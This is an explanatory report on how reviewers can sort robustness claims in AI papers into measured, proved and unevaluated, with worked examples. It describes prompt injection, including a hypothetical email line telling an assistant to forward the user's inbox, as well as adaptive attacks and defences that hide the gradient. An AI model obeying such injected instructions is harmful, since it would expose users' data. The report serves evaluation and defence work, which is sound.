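# Classifying the evidence for robustness claims in reviews of AI research

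## What a robustness claim says

An AI system is robust when it keeps behaving as it should after its inputs or surroundings change. The change may be a smudge on a camera lens, a new hospital scanner that produces darker images, or a person altering an input to cause an error. Researchers study robustness because a system can score well on its developers' test data and then fail in use. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) give an example in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis in the journal *Synthese*. A program that graded photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease did as well as certified ophthalmologists in development, but in a field study in Thailand, poor lighting prevented it from grading many of the photographs.

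Papers on AI systems often include a claim that the system is robust. A full robustness claim is a statement that a named system keeps a stated behaviour, to a stated standard, under stated changes. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similarly worded definition for auditors. Many claims in papers leave out some of these details, so a reviewer has to work out what the claim is before weighing the evidence for it.

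### Robustness, reliability and safety

Robustness is easily confused with reliability and safety. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework that is now under revision, takes its definitions of all three from an international standard. A robust system maintains its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given length of time under given conditions. A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.

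A classifier that sorts parts in one factory for a year without a failure, always under the same lamps, is reliable, but its record doesn't show how it would perform under different lamps. Robustness also doesn't imply safety. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison however the user words the question is robust to rewording, and this makes it more dangerous.

Papers differ on what robustness covers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety. The paper excludes deliberate attacks, so a good robustness score on its scale is not evidence that an agent can withstand them. It also leaves safety out of the overall score, on the grounds that an average would hide the most important case, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the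 other 1%.

### Why "robust" means nothing by itself

Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is always a relation between two things. One is the target, which should stay stable. The other is the modifier, which changes. A complete statement also needs a domain (how far the modifier may change) and a tolerance (how far the target may move before it counts as unstable). Their formal version reads

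$$d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M=m)\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M$$

Here $T$ is the target, $M$ the modifier, $D_M$ the domain and $\alpha_T$ the tolerance. The function $d_T$ measures how far the target has moved, and $do(M=m)$ is notation from causal inference for intervening to set the modifier to the value $m$. Because the condition must hold for all values in the domain, one value that moves the target beyond the tolerance breaks robustness, however unlikely that value is. The definition covers what would happen under each change, whether or not anyone has made it, so a claim can extend well beyond the tests that support it.

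Freiesleben and Grote's running example is a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Suppose a paper calls it robust. If the target is diagnostic accuracy and the modifier is the make of the X-ray machine, the claim can be checked by testing the model on images from other machines. Those results do not help if the modifier is a faint pattern that an attacker adds to the image. The target can change too. Hospitals may want the model to highlight the parts of the image that led to its answer, and the claim may then be that the highlighting stays the same when a little noise is added to the image. They cite studies in which it did not. A model can have any one of these three properties without the others.

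Calling a method "robust" is not always praise. The same highlighting methods are robust to a change of model, in the sense that the picture they produce depends little on which model it is supposed to explain. This is a defect, because an explanation that stays the same when the model changes hardly explains the model.

Leaving the domain open does not make a robustness claim stronger. Every learned model does worse under some conditions, a point Freiesleben and Grote base on the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory. Calling a model "robust" without stating any limits is therefore false if taken literally. A charitable reader will treat the claim as incomplete and fill in whatever change they happen to worry about.

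Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues reviewed several hundred papers for *A.I. Robustness* and judged the notion of robustness ill-defined. The general definition they report concerns errors in a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Owotogbe and colleagues define robustness by changes to inputs or operating conditions, so a network could easily be robust under one definition but not the other.

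### The parts of a claim

It helps reviewers to split a robustness claim into five parts. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when its test images carry Gaussian noise of a stated severity. (Gaussian noise is a small random amount, drawn from a bell curve, added to each pixel.) The table fills in this example with invented figures and adds a second claim about the same classifier.

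| Part of the claim | Claim about noise | Claim about an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Classifier A, version 2.1 | Classifier A, version 2.1 |
| Behaviour required | Names the object in the photograph correctly | Names the object in the photograph correctly |
| Acceptance criterion | Right on at least 90% of noisy test images | Right on at least 60% of test images under every allowed change |
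| Changes covered | Gaussian noise of one stated strength | Any change that moves each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255 |
| Who or what chooses the change | Chance | An attacker who knows the whole model |

The version matters because evidence applies to the version the researchers tested. Retraining the model counts as making a new version, and so does changing the routine that shrinks photographs before they reach it. Owotogbe and colleagues add that the system under assessment may include services, software frameworks and infrastructure as well as the model. A test of the model alone therefore does not settle a claim about the whole system.

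Acceptance criteria can be absolute or relative, and the two kinds can rank systems in opposite orders. Rabanser and colleagues compute robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal conditions, with a ceiling of 1. An agent that completes 40% of its tasks in both conditions scores 1, while one that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, even though it completes about twice as many tasks under the changed conditions. The ratio is a sensible measure of stability but a poor guide to whether a system is good enough. Freiesleben and Grote concede a similar limitation of their own definition when they say that a robustness analysis is only worth doing on a model that already performs adequately under its training conditions.

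Evidence supports a robustness claim only for the changes that were tested. Results for noise don't establish robustness to blur or fog, and results for mild noise don't establish robustness to heavy noise. Some claims, including both in the table, cover alterations to each input. Others cover a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use, such as data from a new group of patients.

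The last part, who or what chooses the change, is easy to overlook. Suppose that for some photograph one noise pattern in a million produces a wrong answer. Under random noise the classifier will get that photograph right almost every time, but an attacker who can find the pattern will make it fail every time. For this reason *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of image classifiers, keeps two kinds of test apart. It averages accuracy over the types and severities of ordinary image corruptions, since no attacker chooses them, and counts the worst case for attacks.

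A claim about an attacker also needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. This term is also used loosely. Croce and colleagues, like much of the literature on images, define the threat model by the set of allowed changes and state separately that the attacker knows the model completely. A reviewer should look for all three items, because a classifier that withstands an attacker limited to a thousand queries may fail immediately against one who has a copy of it.

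### Robust accuracy

For classifiers, the standard way to put a number on a claim about attackers is robust accuracy. It needs a perturbation set, which is the set of all changes to an input that the claim covers. The commonest one for images allows every pixel value to move by at most a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, the radius:

$$\Delta = \{\delta : |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } j\}$$

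Take $n$ test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and write $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer to $x$. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which every allowed change leaves the answer right:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta \,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The allowed changes include leaving the image as it is, so an image that the classifier gets wrong from the start counts as 0, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. It is usually much lower. The top classifier on the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues printed correctly classified 92.23% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Under the best attacks at a radius of 8/255 (8 steps on the usual scale of brightness),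 it correctly classified 66.56%.

Strictly speaking, that second figure is not its robust accuracy. Nobody can find the exact value by testing every altered image, because there are too many. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and if each can move up to 8 whole steps either way, there are roughly $17^{3072}$ altered versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Other methods avoid testing every version, but Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so in practice no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow.

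### Closing in from two sides

Researchers bound the figure instead. In this literature, an attack is a search for an allowed change that makes the answer wrong. Finding one such change is enough to remove an image from the count, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is robust, because the search may have missed one. The images that survive an attack therefore include all the robust ones and possibly some others, so their share is an upper bound. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) likewise says that accuracy under attack gives a guarantee only for the fixed set of attacks that the researchers ran.

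Proofs err in the other direction. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a neural network. If it proves that no allowed change can spoil the answer to an image, that image belongs in the count. If it finds no proof, the image may still be robust. The share of test inputs that the classifier handles correctly and for which the verifier found a proof is the certified accuracy, and it is a lower bound so long as the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. Together:

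$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier is robust on 60 of 100 test images, an attack breaks 25, and 15 stay undecided. Robust accuracy is then somewhere between 60%, if all 15 can be broken, and 75%, if none can. If a better attack breaks 9 of the undecided images and a longer run of the verifier proves 4 more, the range shrinks to 64–66%, with 2 images still undecided. A paper that reported only the attack results would have given 75% before this extra work and 66% after it, even though the classifier was the same.

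This range also describes only these 100 images, so it is not a statistical margin of error. A claim about photographs in general has to add sampling uncertainty, which is about 10 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level for 100 randomly chosen images and a share near 60%.

The two bounds sometimes meet. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) tested a classifier of handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. It found a damaging change within that radius for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest, so the classifier's robust accuracy on this test set is exactly 95.62%.

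At other times the accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy stay far apart, and the reason may lie with the verifier. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. They trained the first so that a verifier could handle it, and the second only to resist attacks. The first keeps 68.39% accuracy under attack and the verifier proves 65.08%, so its true figure lies in the narrow range between them. The second keeps 72.41% under attack, but the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Melis and colleagues enter its certified accuracy as roughly zero, which is no evidence that the network is fragile. Its true figure could lie almost anywhere below 72.41%, so the results do not show which network is more robust.

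Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds off their leaderboard because the bounds are often far too low for networks that were not trained to make proofs easier. This is a fair choice for ranking classifiers, but it means the leaderboard's "robust accuracy" figures are upper bounds, as are those in most papers that use the term. Anyone who relies on such a figure is trusting that the search for adversarial examples missed little.

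### Where claims enter a review

A systematic literature review examines existing studies using a procedure fixed in advance, so that others can check and repeat it. The reviewers search databases with set terms, screen the results against written criteria, extract the same items from every remaining paper, and synthesise them, which means combining them into an answer. The number of papers falls steeply along the way. Tocchetti and colleagues collected about 100,000 records, had 35,800 after removing duplicates and papers from outside their ten-year window, kept 1,800 after reading abstracts, analysed 560 and summarised around 370. Choices at the search stage affect every later stage. Owotogbe and colleagues, who cut 2,890 records to 74, required words such as "practitioner" and "interview" in their database searches and acknowledge that this may have excluded relevant work. Extraction is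 the right stage for sorting evidence, because the reviewer has the full paper open and can fill in the five parts of each claim and record whether a test, a proof or neither supports it. During screening, reviewers usually read only the abstract, which may contain little more than the word "robust", and by the time of synthesis a figure may have lost the conditions attached to it.

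## Sorting claims into measured, proved and unevaluated

During extraction, a reviewer puts each robustness claim into one of three classes. A measured claim is supported by tests of a system and holds only under the conditions tested. A proved claim is supported by a mathematical proof about a defined model, property and set of changes. An unevaluated claim is a whole claim or part of one that the paper neither tests nor proves.

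The classification applies to individual claims rather than whole papers, because one paper often mixes kinds of support. For a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, Wielinga (2026) classified 20 papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS as empirical, theoretical or hybrid. Thirteen were hybrid. A reader who knows that a paper is hybrid knows that it contains an experiment and a theorem, but not which of them, if either, supports a given claim in the abstract.

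### The procedure

1. Copy the sentence that makes the claim, word for word, and note the page. If it joins several claims, split it and treat each one separately.
2. Fill in the five parts of the claim, from the system and its version to who or what chooses the change. Use the whole paper, and write "not stated" for anything its authors leave out.
3. Find the table, figure or theorem that the authors offer as support.
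4. Fill in the same five parts for that support and compare them with the parts of the claim.
5. Classify the overlap as measured or proved, and whatever the support does not reach as unevaluated.

Sorting claims takes time. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of overstatement in machine learning papers, found 10,641 claims in 872 papers, or about 12 per paper. It counted any sentence in an abstract or introduction that presents an original finding central to the paper. Few of these claims will concern robustness, but a reviewer has to read all of a paper's claims to find the ones that do.

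In step 3, a reviewer can easily accept the wrong support. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Of 53 numbers that lacked proper support, 47 were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. A reviewer who only checked that a number appeared somewhere in the results would pass nearly all of these. A reviewer can also mistake repetition for evidence, as when a conclusion restates the abstract. To prevent this, *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) gives the language model that judges claims a sheet of the paper's methods and results. Its instructions allow the model to use the paragraph around a claim to understand the claim, but not as evidence for it.

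In step 4, the evidence may fall short of the claim in any of the five parts, or it may address the whole claim and contradict it. If a paper claims at least 90% accuracy under noise but its table shows 85%, the reviewer records the claim the table supports, which is 85% accuracy, and notes that the paper's own test contradicted the original claim.

### The evidence record

The evidence record is the reviewer's entry for one claim. It needs these fields:

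- the exact sentence and its location
- the five parts, with the claimed and the supported scope side by side wherever they differ
- the table, figure or theorem offered as support
- the result, with counts as well as percentages
- the class
- the part left unevaluated
- the assumptions and other known limits
- who produced the evidence, and who filled in the record

Counts matter because "94%" could be 47 of 50 cases or 4,700 of 5,000. The field for who produced the evidence follows *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, which advises reviewers to label company materials as first-party evidence unless technical publications or independent evaluations support them. The survey's own extraction template is longer and includes how long the tests ran and which events should trigger new ones.

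### A worked example

A hypothetical paper describes a filter that checks incoming emails before an AI assistant reads them. According to the abstract, the filter "resists prompt injection, provably tolerates single-character edits and generalises to new languages". In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a line in an email telling the assistant to forward the user's inbox to a stranger.

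The paper's only table of results covers 1,000 English emails. Half carry hidden instructions based on five published templates, and half are harmless. The filter blocked 470 of the 500 attacks and let through 480 of the 500 harmless emails. Its attack success rate, the share of attacks that got through, is 6%. The record also has to include the figure for harmless emails, because a filter that blocked every email would have an attack success rate of zero.

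The paper also has a theorem. The filter counts every run of three consecutive characters in an email (a trigram), multiplies each count by a weight learned in training, and adds up the results to get a score $s(x)$. It blocks the email if the score is above a threshold. No weight is larger than 0.05 or smaller than −0.05. Replacing one character alters at most three trigrams, and each alteration swaps one weight for another, which moves the score by at most 0.10. So for an email $x$ and an edited version $x'$,

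$$|s(x') - s(x)| \le 3 \times 0.10 = 0.30$$

Inserting a character removes at most two trigrams and adds at most three, and deleting one does the reverse, so these edits move the score by at most 0.25. If an email's score is more than 0.30 from the threshold, no single-character edit can change the filter's decision. The filter classifies 950 test emails correctly, and 820 of those are far enough from the threshold for the theorem to apply.

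On new languages there is only a remark in the discussion that every alphabet has trigrams. The three records look like this:

| Field | Prompt injection | Single-character edits | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence (abstract) | "resists prompt injection" | "provably tolerates single-character edits" | "generalises to new languages" |
| System and version | Filter B, version 1.0 | Filter B, version 1.0, as a scoring formula | Filter B, version 1.0 |
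| Behaviour required | Blocks attacks, lets harmless emails through | Decides correctly before and after the edit | Not stated |
| Acceptance criterion | Not stated | Correct under every allowed edit | Not stated |
| Changes covered | Claimed: any prompt injection. Tested: five published templates, in English | Claimed and proved: any one replacement, insertion or deletion | Claimed: any new language. Tested: none |
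| Who or what chooses the change | Claimed: not stated. Tested: attackers unaware of this filter | An attacker who knows the whole filter | The senders, by writing in their own language |
| Support offered | Results table | Theorem, applied to the test set | A remark in the discussion |
| Result | 30 of 500 attacks got through (6%); 20 of 500 harmless emails blocked (4%) | Certified accuracy 82% (820 of 1,000) | None |
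| Class | Measured | Proved | Unevaluated |
| Part left unevaluated | Other templates; other languages; adaptive attacks, which someone designs with knowledge of the filter | Edits to the 130 emails that the filter gets right but scores too close to the threshold | The whole claim |
| Assumptions and limits | The templates resemble real attacks | The running code computes the formula exactly | None stated |
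| Evidence produced by | The filter's developers | The filter's developers | Nobody |

The measured and proved claims are both narrower than the abstract suggests. Readers would probably take "resists prompt injection" to include an attacker who studies the filter, which nobody tested. They would take "provably tolerates" to cover every email, but the theorem covers 82% of the test set. The proved claim also has little to do with prompt injection, because an attacker can rewrite the whole email and the theorem only applies to someone who changes one character.

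### Hard cases

Some proofs have a small chance of error. Randomized smoothing, for example, certifies a classifier from a random sample of its answers to noisy copies of an input, and that sample may be unrepresentative. Such a certificate still counts as proved because, if correct, it covers every change in the perturbation set, including those nobody tried. The record should give the stated probability of error and note whether it applies to each input or to the whole test set. If each of 1,000 certificates has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, one will be wrong on average. A test result with a confidence interval is still a measured claim, because the interval only accounts for chance in drawing the test cases.

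Tests can prove a claim when there are few enough changes to try them all. A 1,000-character email can be edited in about 190,000 ways by replacing, inserting or deleting one standard keyboard character. A computer could easily run the filter on every edited version of the 130 doubtful emails. If no edit changed a decision, the filter's developers would have a proof by exhaustion for those emails and characters, and that part of the claim would move from unevaluated to proved.

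Papers often prove a theorem about a simplified model and test the real one. For example, the theorem may cover a network with one layer, while the experiments use one with a hundred. The proved claim about the small network and the measured claim about the large one need separate records, with different entries under "system". The phrase "provably robust" applies only to the small network, however well the tests on the large one turn out. If the tests show that the theorem predicts the real system's behaviour well, that is also a measured finding.

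A claim's class depends on its evidence, not on whether it uses the word "prove". James and colleagues reworded a claim from a published paper several times without changing the evidence. One version began "We formally prove", although the paper supported the claim only with observations, plots and correlations. Their scoring model, which rates overstatement from 0 to 1, gave this version 0.85 and a cautious version 0.1. In the present scheme, both versions would be classified as measured, with the same scope and the same result.

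Simulations produce measured claims about the simulated system. If a robot arm picks up 95 of 100 cups in a simulated kitchen, the record should list both the system and the changes covered as "simulated". The arm's performance in a real kitchen stays unevaluated until someone tests it there or shows that the simulator predicts the relevant results. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats the simulator as part of the evidence, so the simulator's physics, sensing, contact, delays and failures all need checking against physical outcomes, even if its images look realistic.

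Arguments from design are harder to classify. Suppose the filter's developers write that hidden formatting cannot fool it because it strips all formatting first. This could become a proof if they defined formatting, stated what the stripping step removes, and showed that two emails differing only in formatting always reach the scoring step as the same text. The NeurIPS author checklist, which Wielinga reproduces, sets a similar standard for theoretical results. It requires a full set of assumptions and a complete proof, with any informal proof backed by a formal one. An argument that falls short of this standard gives a reason to expect robustness, but the claim remains unevaluated.

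Results cited from another study are unevaluated in the paper that cites them. If the cited study tested the same version of the same system, the reviewer records the result directly from that study, which also prevents one experiment from being counted twice when two papers mention it. More often, the cited study tested something similar but not identical. In *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, an audit of measurements from their own company's AI agents, Creadore and Woakz (2026) discuss several published evaluations of other agents but decline to apply any of the figures to their own system.

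### Kinds of unevaluated claim

The reason a claim is unevaluated is worth recording because it determines what the reviewer does next. The examples again use the invented filter.

| Kind | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | "The filter is robust to typing errors", with no test, theorem or reference | Check the appendices and any released code, then ask the authors |
| Borrowed result | "Trigram filters withstand misspelling", with a reference to another paper | Open the other paper and make a separate record |
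| Extrapolation | Tests in English, a claim about every language | Record the range tested and how far beyond it the claim goes |
| Promise of future tests | "We will evaluate voice messages in future work" | Look for a later version of the paper |

Extrapolation is the kind of unevaluated claim that reviewers most easily miss, because the paper reports a real result for a similar claim. *PaperCritic* (2026), which trains AI systems to review papers, counts unsupported extrapolation as a soundness fault, along with overclaiming and missing steps in a proof. A plainly worded promise is much less of a problem. The NeurIPS checklist accepts ambitions as motivation so long as it is clear that the paper does not achieve them. An author who writes "we have not tested voice messages" has made no robustness claim about them.

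A claim marked unevaluated may still be true. The invented filter may work well in Portuguese, but the paper gives no grounds for thinking so. Creadore and Woakz likewise explain that "not established" in their own audit describes the limits of what they checked and is not a finding that an ability is absent. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a paper on how training methods affect models, counts failed and untested claims separately in a public scorecard of its own claims: 18 supported, 5 failed, 2 untested and 1 mixed. One of the untested claims needed an experiment that nobody had built. The other had an experiment, but a control check signalled a problem, and under rules fixed in advance no result could be read from it. A robustness claim can also be unevaluated because the test someone ran was invalid.

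A reviewer who treated unevaluated claims as false would conclude that the filter fails in every language except English, which is another claim nobody has tested.

### How often claims lack support

In an early count, *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) checked 121 papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference, then known as NIPS, for the steps needed to conclude that a new method works. The papers were all on methods that learn to predict from labelled examples. All but one tested on real data, and 66 (55%) compared the new method with the best existing ones. Only 39 (32%) gave confidence intervals, and none of these explained how they were calculated. Just 11 (9%) compared the method with an uninformed baseline, which is roughly a guess, and 4 made a formal statistical comparison. No paper did both, so none had the complete argument.

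That review is about whether methods work at all, not about robustness, though one item comes close. Király and colleagues checked whether each paper made clear what its results generalise to, such as the one trained model or the same algorithm trained again. Of the 121 papers, 9 (7%) did. These figures are for one conference nine years ago, and they measure how often papers omitted steps, not how often their conclusions were false.

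*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a study by Fazekas and Kovács of 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing, in which about 30% reported inconsistent performance figures. James and colleagues collected far more claims than the other studies here, but they did so to train software that detects overstatement, and they kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. Their sample is therefore a poor basis for estimating how common overstatement is.

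Of the reviews, *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a count of robustness claims that lack a test or a proof. It surveys 74 papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measure properties such as fairness and robustness in addition to ordinary performance. The papers rarely state the scope and assumptions of their measures explicitly, and 59 give no advice on how developers should use the results. The selection favours highly cited papers, so these omissions are not confined to obscure work. But neither this survey nor the other reviews check individual robustness claims against their support, so they give no basis for estimating the percentage that lack a test or a proof.

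### Schemes with more classes

Other schemes have more than three classes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* divides evidence into four forms, each with its own main limit. The last column of the table shows which of this report's three classes each form would fall into.

| Form of evidence | What it supports | Main limit | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Properties of an explicit model | Whether the model and its assumptions fit reality | Proved |
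| Statistical | Claims about probabilities and reliability | Whether the sample represents the cases of interest | Usually measured; proved for a certificate with a stated probability |
| Empirical | Behaviour seen in controlled tests | Which scenarios the tests covered | Measured |
| Operational | Behaviour in real use | What the system happened to meet and what people reported | Measured, if the records show which changes occurred |

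The fourfold division separates laboratory tests from experience in use better than the threefold one does. A robot may go a year without a recorded accident because it is safe, or because its owners were cautious or lucky, so a reader should know when a claim rests on such evidence. The division has two drawbacks. It classifies evidence, so it has no place for a claim without any. Its forms also overlap, because a confidence interval calculated from a benchmark is both statistical and empirical, and two reviewers could label it differently without either being wrong. A review that needs the extra detail can add the four forms as a field in the record.

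Other schemes grade how well the evidence fits the wording of a claim. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* uses five labels: supported, overstated, contradicted, interpretation and not covered. Under this scheme, "resists prompt injection" would be overstated whether the evidence that fell short was a test or a proof. Creadore and Woakz use six labels, which run from "verified" through "supported", "preliminary", "hypothesis" and "not established" to "rejected". These combine the strength of the evidence with a verdict on the claim, but omit the kind of evidence.

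The class "measured" gives the kind of support a claim has, not its strength. An afternoon of testing with 20 hand-picked emails gets the same label as six months of attacks by specialists, which is a good reason never to publish the class without the rest of the record. Strength depends on the scope, the result and the limits, which have their own fields, and on the confidence ratings that reviewers assign when they combine studies. If the class included strength, reviewers would have to judge quality during extraction, before they had seen the other studies' results.

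The classes also do not form a ranking. For a company worried about prompt injection, the measured claim about the filter is more useful than the proved one. A measurement or proof may also address the wrong thing. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six aspects of rigorous work, including whether the concepts are clear, whether the methods suit the question and whether the findings justify the inferences. Sorting claims deals mainly with the last. If the five templates poorly represent real prompt injection, the claim is still correctly classed as measured, and the problem belongs in the record under assumptions and limits.

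### Agreement between coders

Because sorting involves judgement, two people should do it independently and compare their answers. This is double coding. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of claims that both coders put in the same class, but some of that agreement would occur even if they assigned classes at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

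Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each class. Suppose two coders sort 100 claims. Anna puts 60 in measured, 20 in proved and 20 in unevaluated, and Ben puts 50 in measured, 20 in proved and 30 in unevaluated. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would agree on a given claim with probability $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.40$. If in fact they agree on 80 claims, then

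$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} \approx 0.67$$

They achieved two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. This falls between the thresholds for poor (below 0.40) and excellent (above 0.75) in the convention that Király and colleagues follow.

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most claims, if almost all the claims fall into one class. Suppose each coder calls 96 of 100 claims measured and 4 unevaluated, but they pick different sets of 4. They agree on 92 claims, but chance agreement is about 0.923, so kappa is slightly below zero. Wielinga had this problem with checklist items that had the same answer for nearly every paper, and reported the raw agreement as well. Reviewers should do the same and also publish the full table comparing the coders' labels. Anna and Ben's table would show whether Anna called Ben's extra unevaluated claims measured, which would suggest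 that he reads the scope of a test more strictly.

Coders seem to find claims more reliably than they find the evidence for them. In *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025), four doctoral students marked claims and supporting passages in 100 papers, and other annotators repeated the work for 30 of them. Kappa was 0.66 for claims and only 0.30 for evidence. The papers excluded mathematically heavy subjects, so the study gives little idea of how well people match claims to theorems. When sorting claims, two coders can disagree about a class because they were looking at different tables. A separate field recording the support offered for each claim makes this easy to spot.

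Agreement also depends on which coders are paired. In the study by Király and colleagues, two of three reviewers, one senior and two junior, read each paper, and the third was brought in if they disagreed. On whether a paper made clear what its results generalise to, the two juniors reached 0.91 on a statistic closely related to Cohen's kappa. The senior reviewer reached 0.81 with one of them and 0.14 with the other. High agreement between two people may therefore only reflect a shared habit. A coder's judgements can also change over time. In *Beyond fabrication*, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.89 on 48 claims, but when one of them relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, only 75% of the new labels matched the originals.

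A sensible routine is for both coders to sort a small batch of claims, discuss every disagreement, write down a rule for each, and then sort fresh claims. The reported kappa should come from the fresh claims, before the coders discuss them. A third person can settle any remaining disagreements, and the record should keep both original answers.

### Sorting with language models

Language models could take over some of this work. Wielinga gave Gemini 3.0 Flash the same 20 papers, and it correctly labelled all of them as empirical, theoretical or hybrid. Labelling papers is easier than sorting claims, because almost any paper with a theorem has a heading or numbered statement that marks the theorem. The model did worse on information scattered through the text. It was about 65% accurate in judging whether a paper discusses its broader impact, often because it answered "no" when no section had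 that title. It also missed details in separate supplementary files, which it did not receive. This matters for reviews of robustness claims because authors often put proofs and attack settings in those files.

Matching claims to evidence is closer to what a reviewer needs. Javaji and colleagues tested six models on this task using F1, a score that combines the share of correct passages a model finds with the share of its chosen passages that are correct. The highest model scores were 0.59 for claims and 0.47 for evidence, while pairs of human annotators scored about 0.76 and 0.66 against each other. All six models are at least about two years old, so these scores are better evidence of how hard the task is than of what current models can do.

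More recent studies are only partly reassuring. James and colleagues compared overstatement scores from a panel of eight models with two human experts' ratings of 30 claims. Agreement was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. They then trained a smaller model to predict the panel's scores, but its success mainly shows that it can imitate the panel. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check labels on 191 position papers, and agreement ranged from 0.50 to 1.0 depending on the question. Agreement was perfect on whether a paper states what would prove it wrong, but hardly any did, so a model that always answered "no" would have done nearly as well.

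None of these studies had a model sort robustness claims into measured, proved and unevaluated. Until one does, a reviewer using a model should have two people label a sample of claims by hand, then compare the model's labels with each person's, class by class. Asking the model for the exact table row or theorem behind each answer also helps, much as *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* requires its judge to quote the evidence for every label. A person can check a quoted row against the claim in under a minute, and will notice if it belongs to a different experiment.

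## Robustness measured under attack

In an attack test, someone plays the attacker. They choose a threat model and, for each test case, search within it for a change that makes the system misbehave. The result is an attack success rate or, for a classifier, its accuracy under attack.

An attack search can fail even when a successful attack exists, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness. *RAISED* (2026), which trains AI agents to ignore prompt injections, also ran a published attack program that learns from its own successes which injected texts work. Against most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. Those runs could have been mistaken for evidence of near-perfect robustness, but *RAISED* leaves them out of its results and claims robustness only against attackers who choose their text without studying the model.

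### Four kinds of attack test

| Kind of test | What the tester does | What a low success rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Replays attacks chosen without regard to the defence | The system resists these attacks and perhaps close copies |
| Generic automated attack | Runs a standard search program without changing it | The system resists this program, run for this long |
| Adaptive attack | Studies the defence and designs a search to defeat it | The system resists the best attack these testers could devise |
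| Human testers | Try by hand and learn from each failure | The system resists these people, with their skill, time and incentives |

A high attack success rate is evidence against the system's robustness, whichever test produced it, provided the attacks stayed within the threat model. The kinds of test overlap, since human testers can also study a defence. Some papers use "adaptive" for any program that revises its attempts based on the system's responses, even if nobody redesigned it for the defence. A reviewer should record what the testers adapted as well as the word they used.

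### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which changing it makes the classifier's answer worse. A standard attack called projected gradient descent takes many small steps:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $y$ is the correct answer, $L$ is the loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier's scores are) and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a pixel has moved outside the allowed radius, Proj brings it back within it.

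A defence can stop this search by removing the harmful changes or by spoiling the gradient. If it only spoils the gradient, the harmful changes still exist, and another search method could find them. Developers can spoil the gradient by accident. Suppose they multiply all of a classifier's class scores by 1,000. The highest score is still the highest, so the classifier's answers and robust accuracy stay the same. But its confidence is now so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack stalls. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published classifier whose gradient had vanished in this way for almost every pixel. Dividing its scores by a constant made the attack work again.

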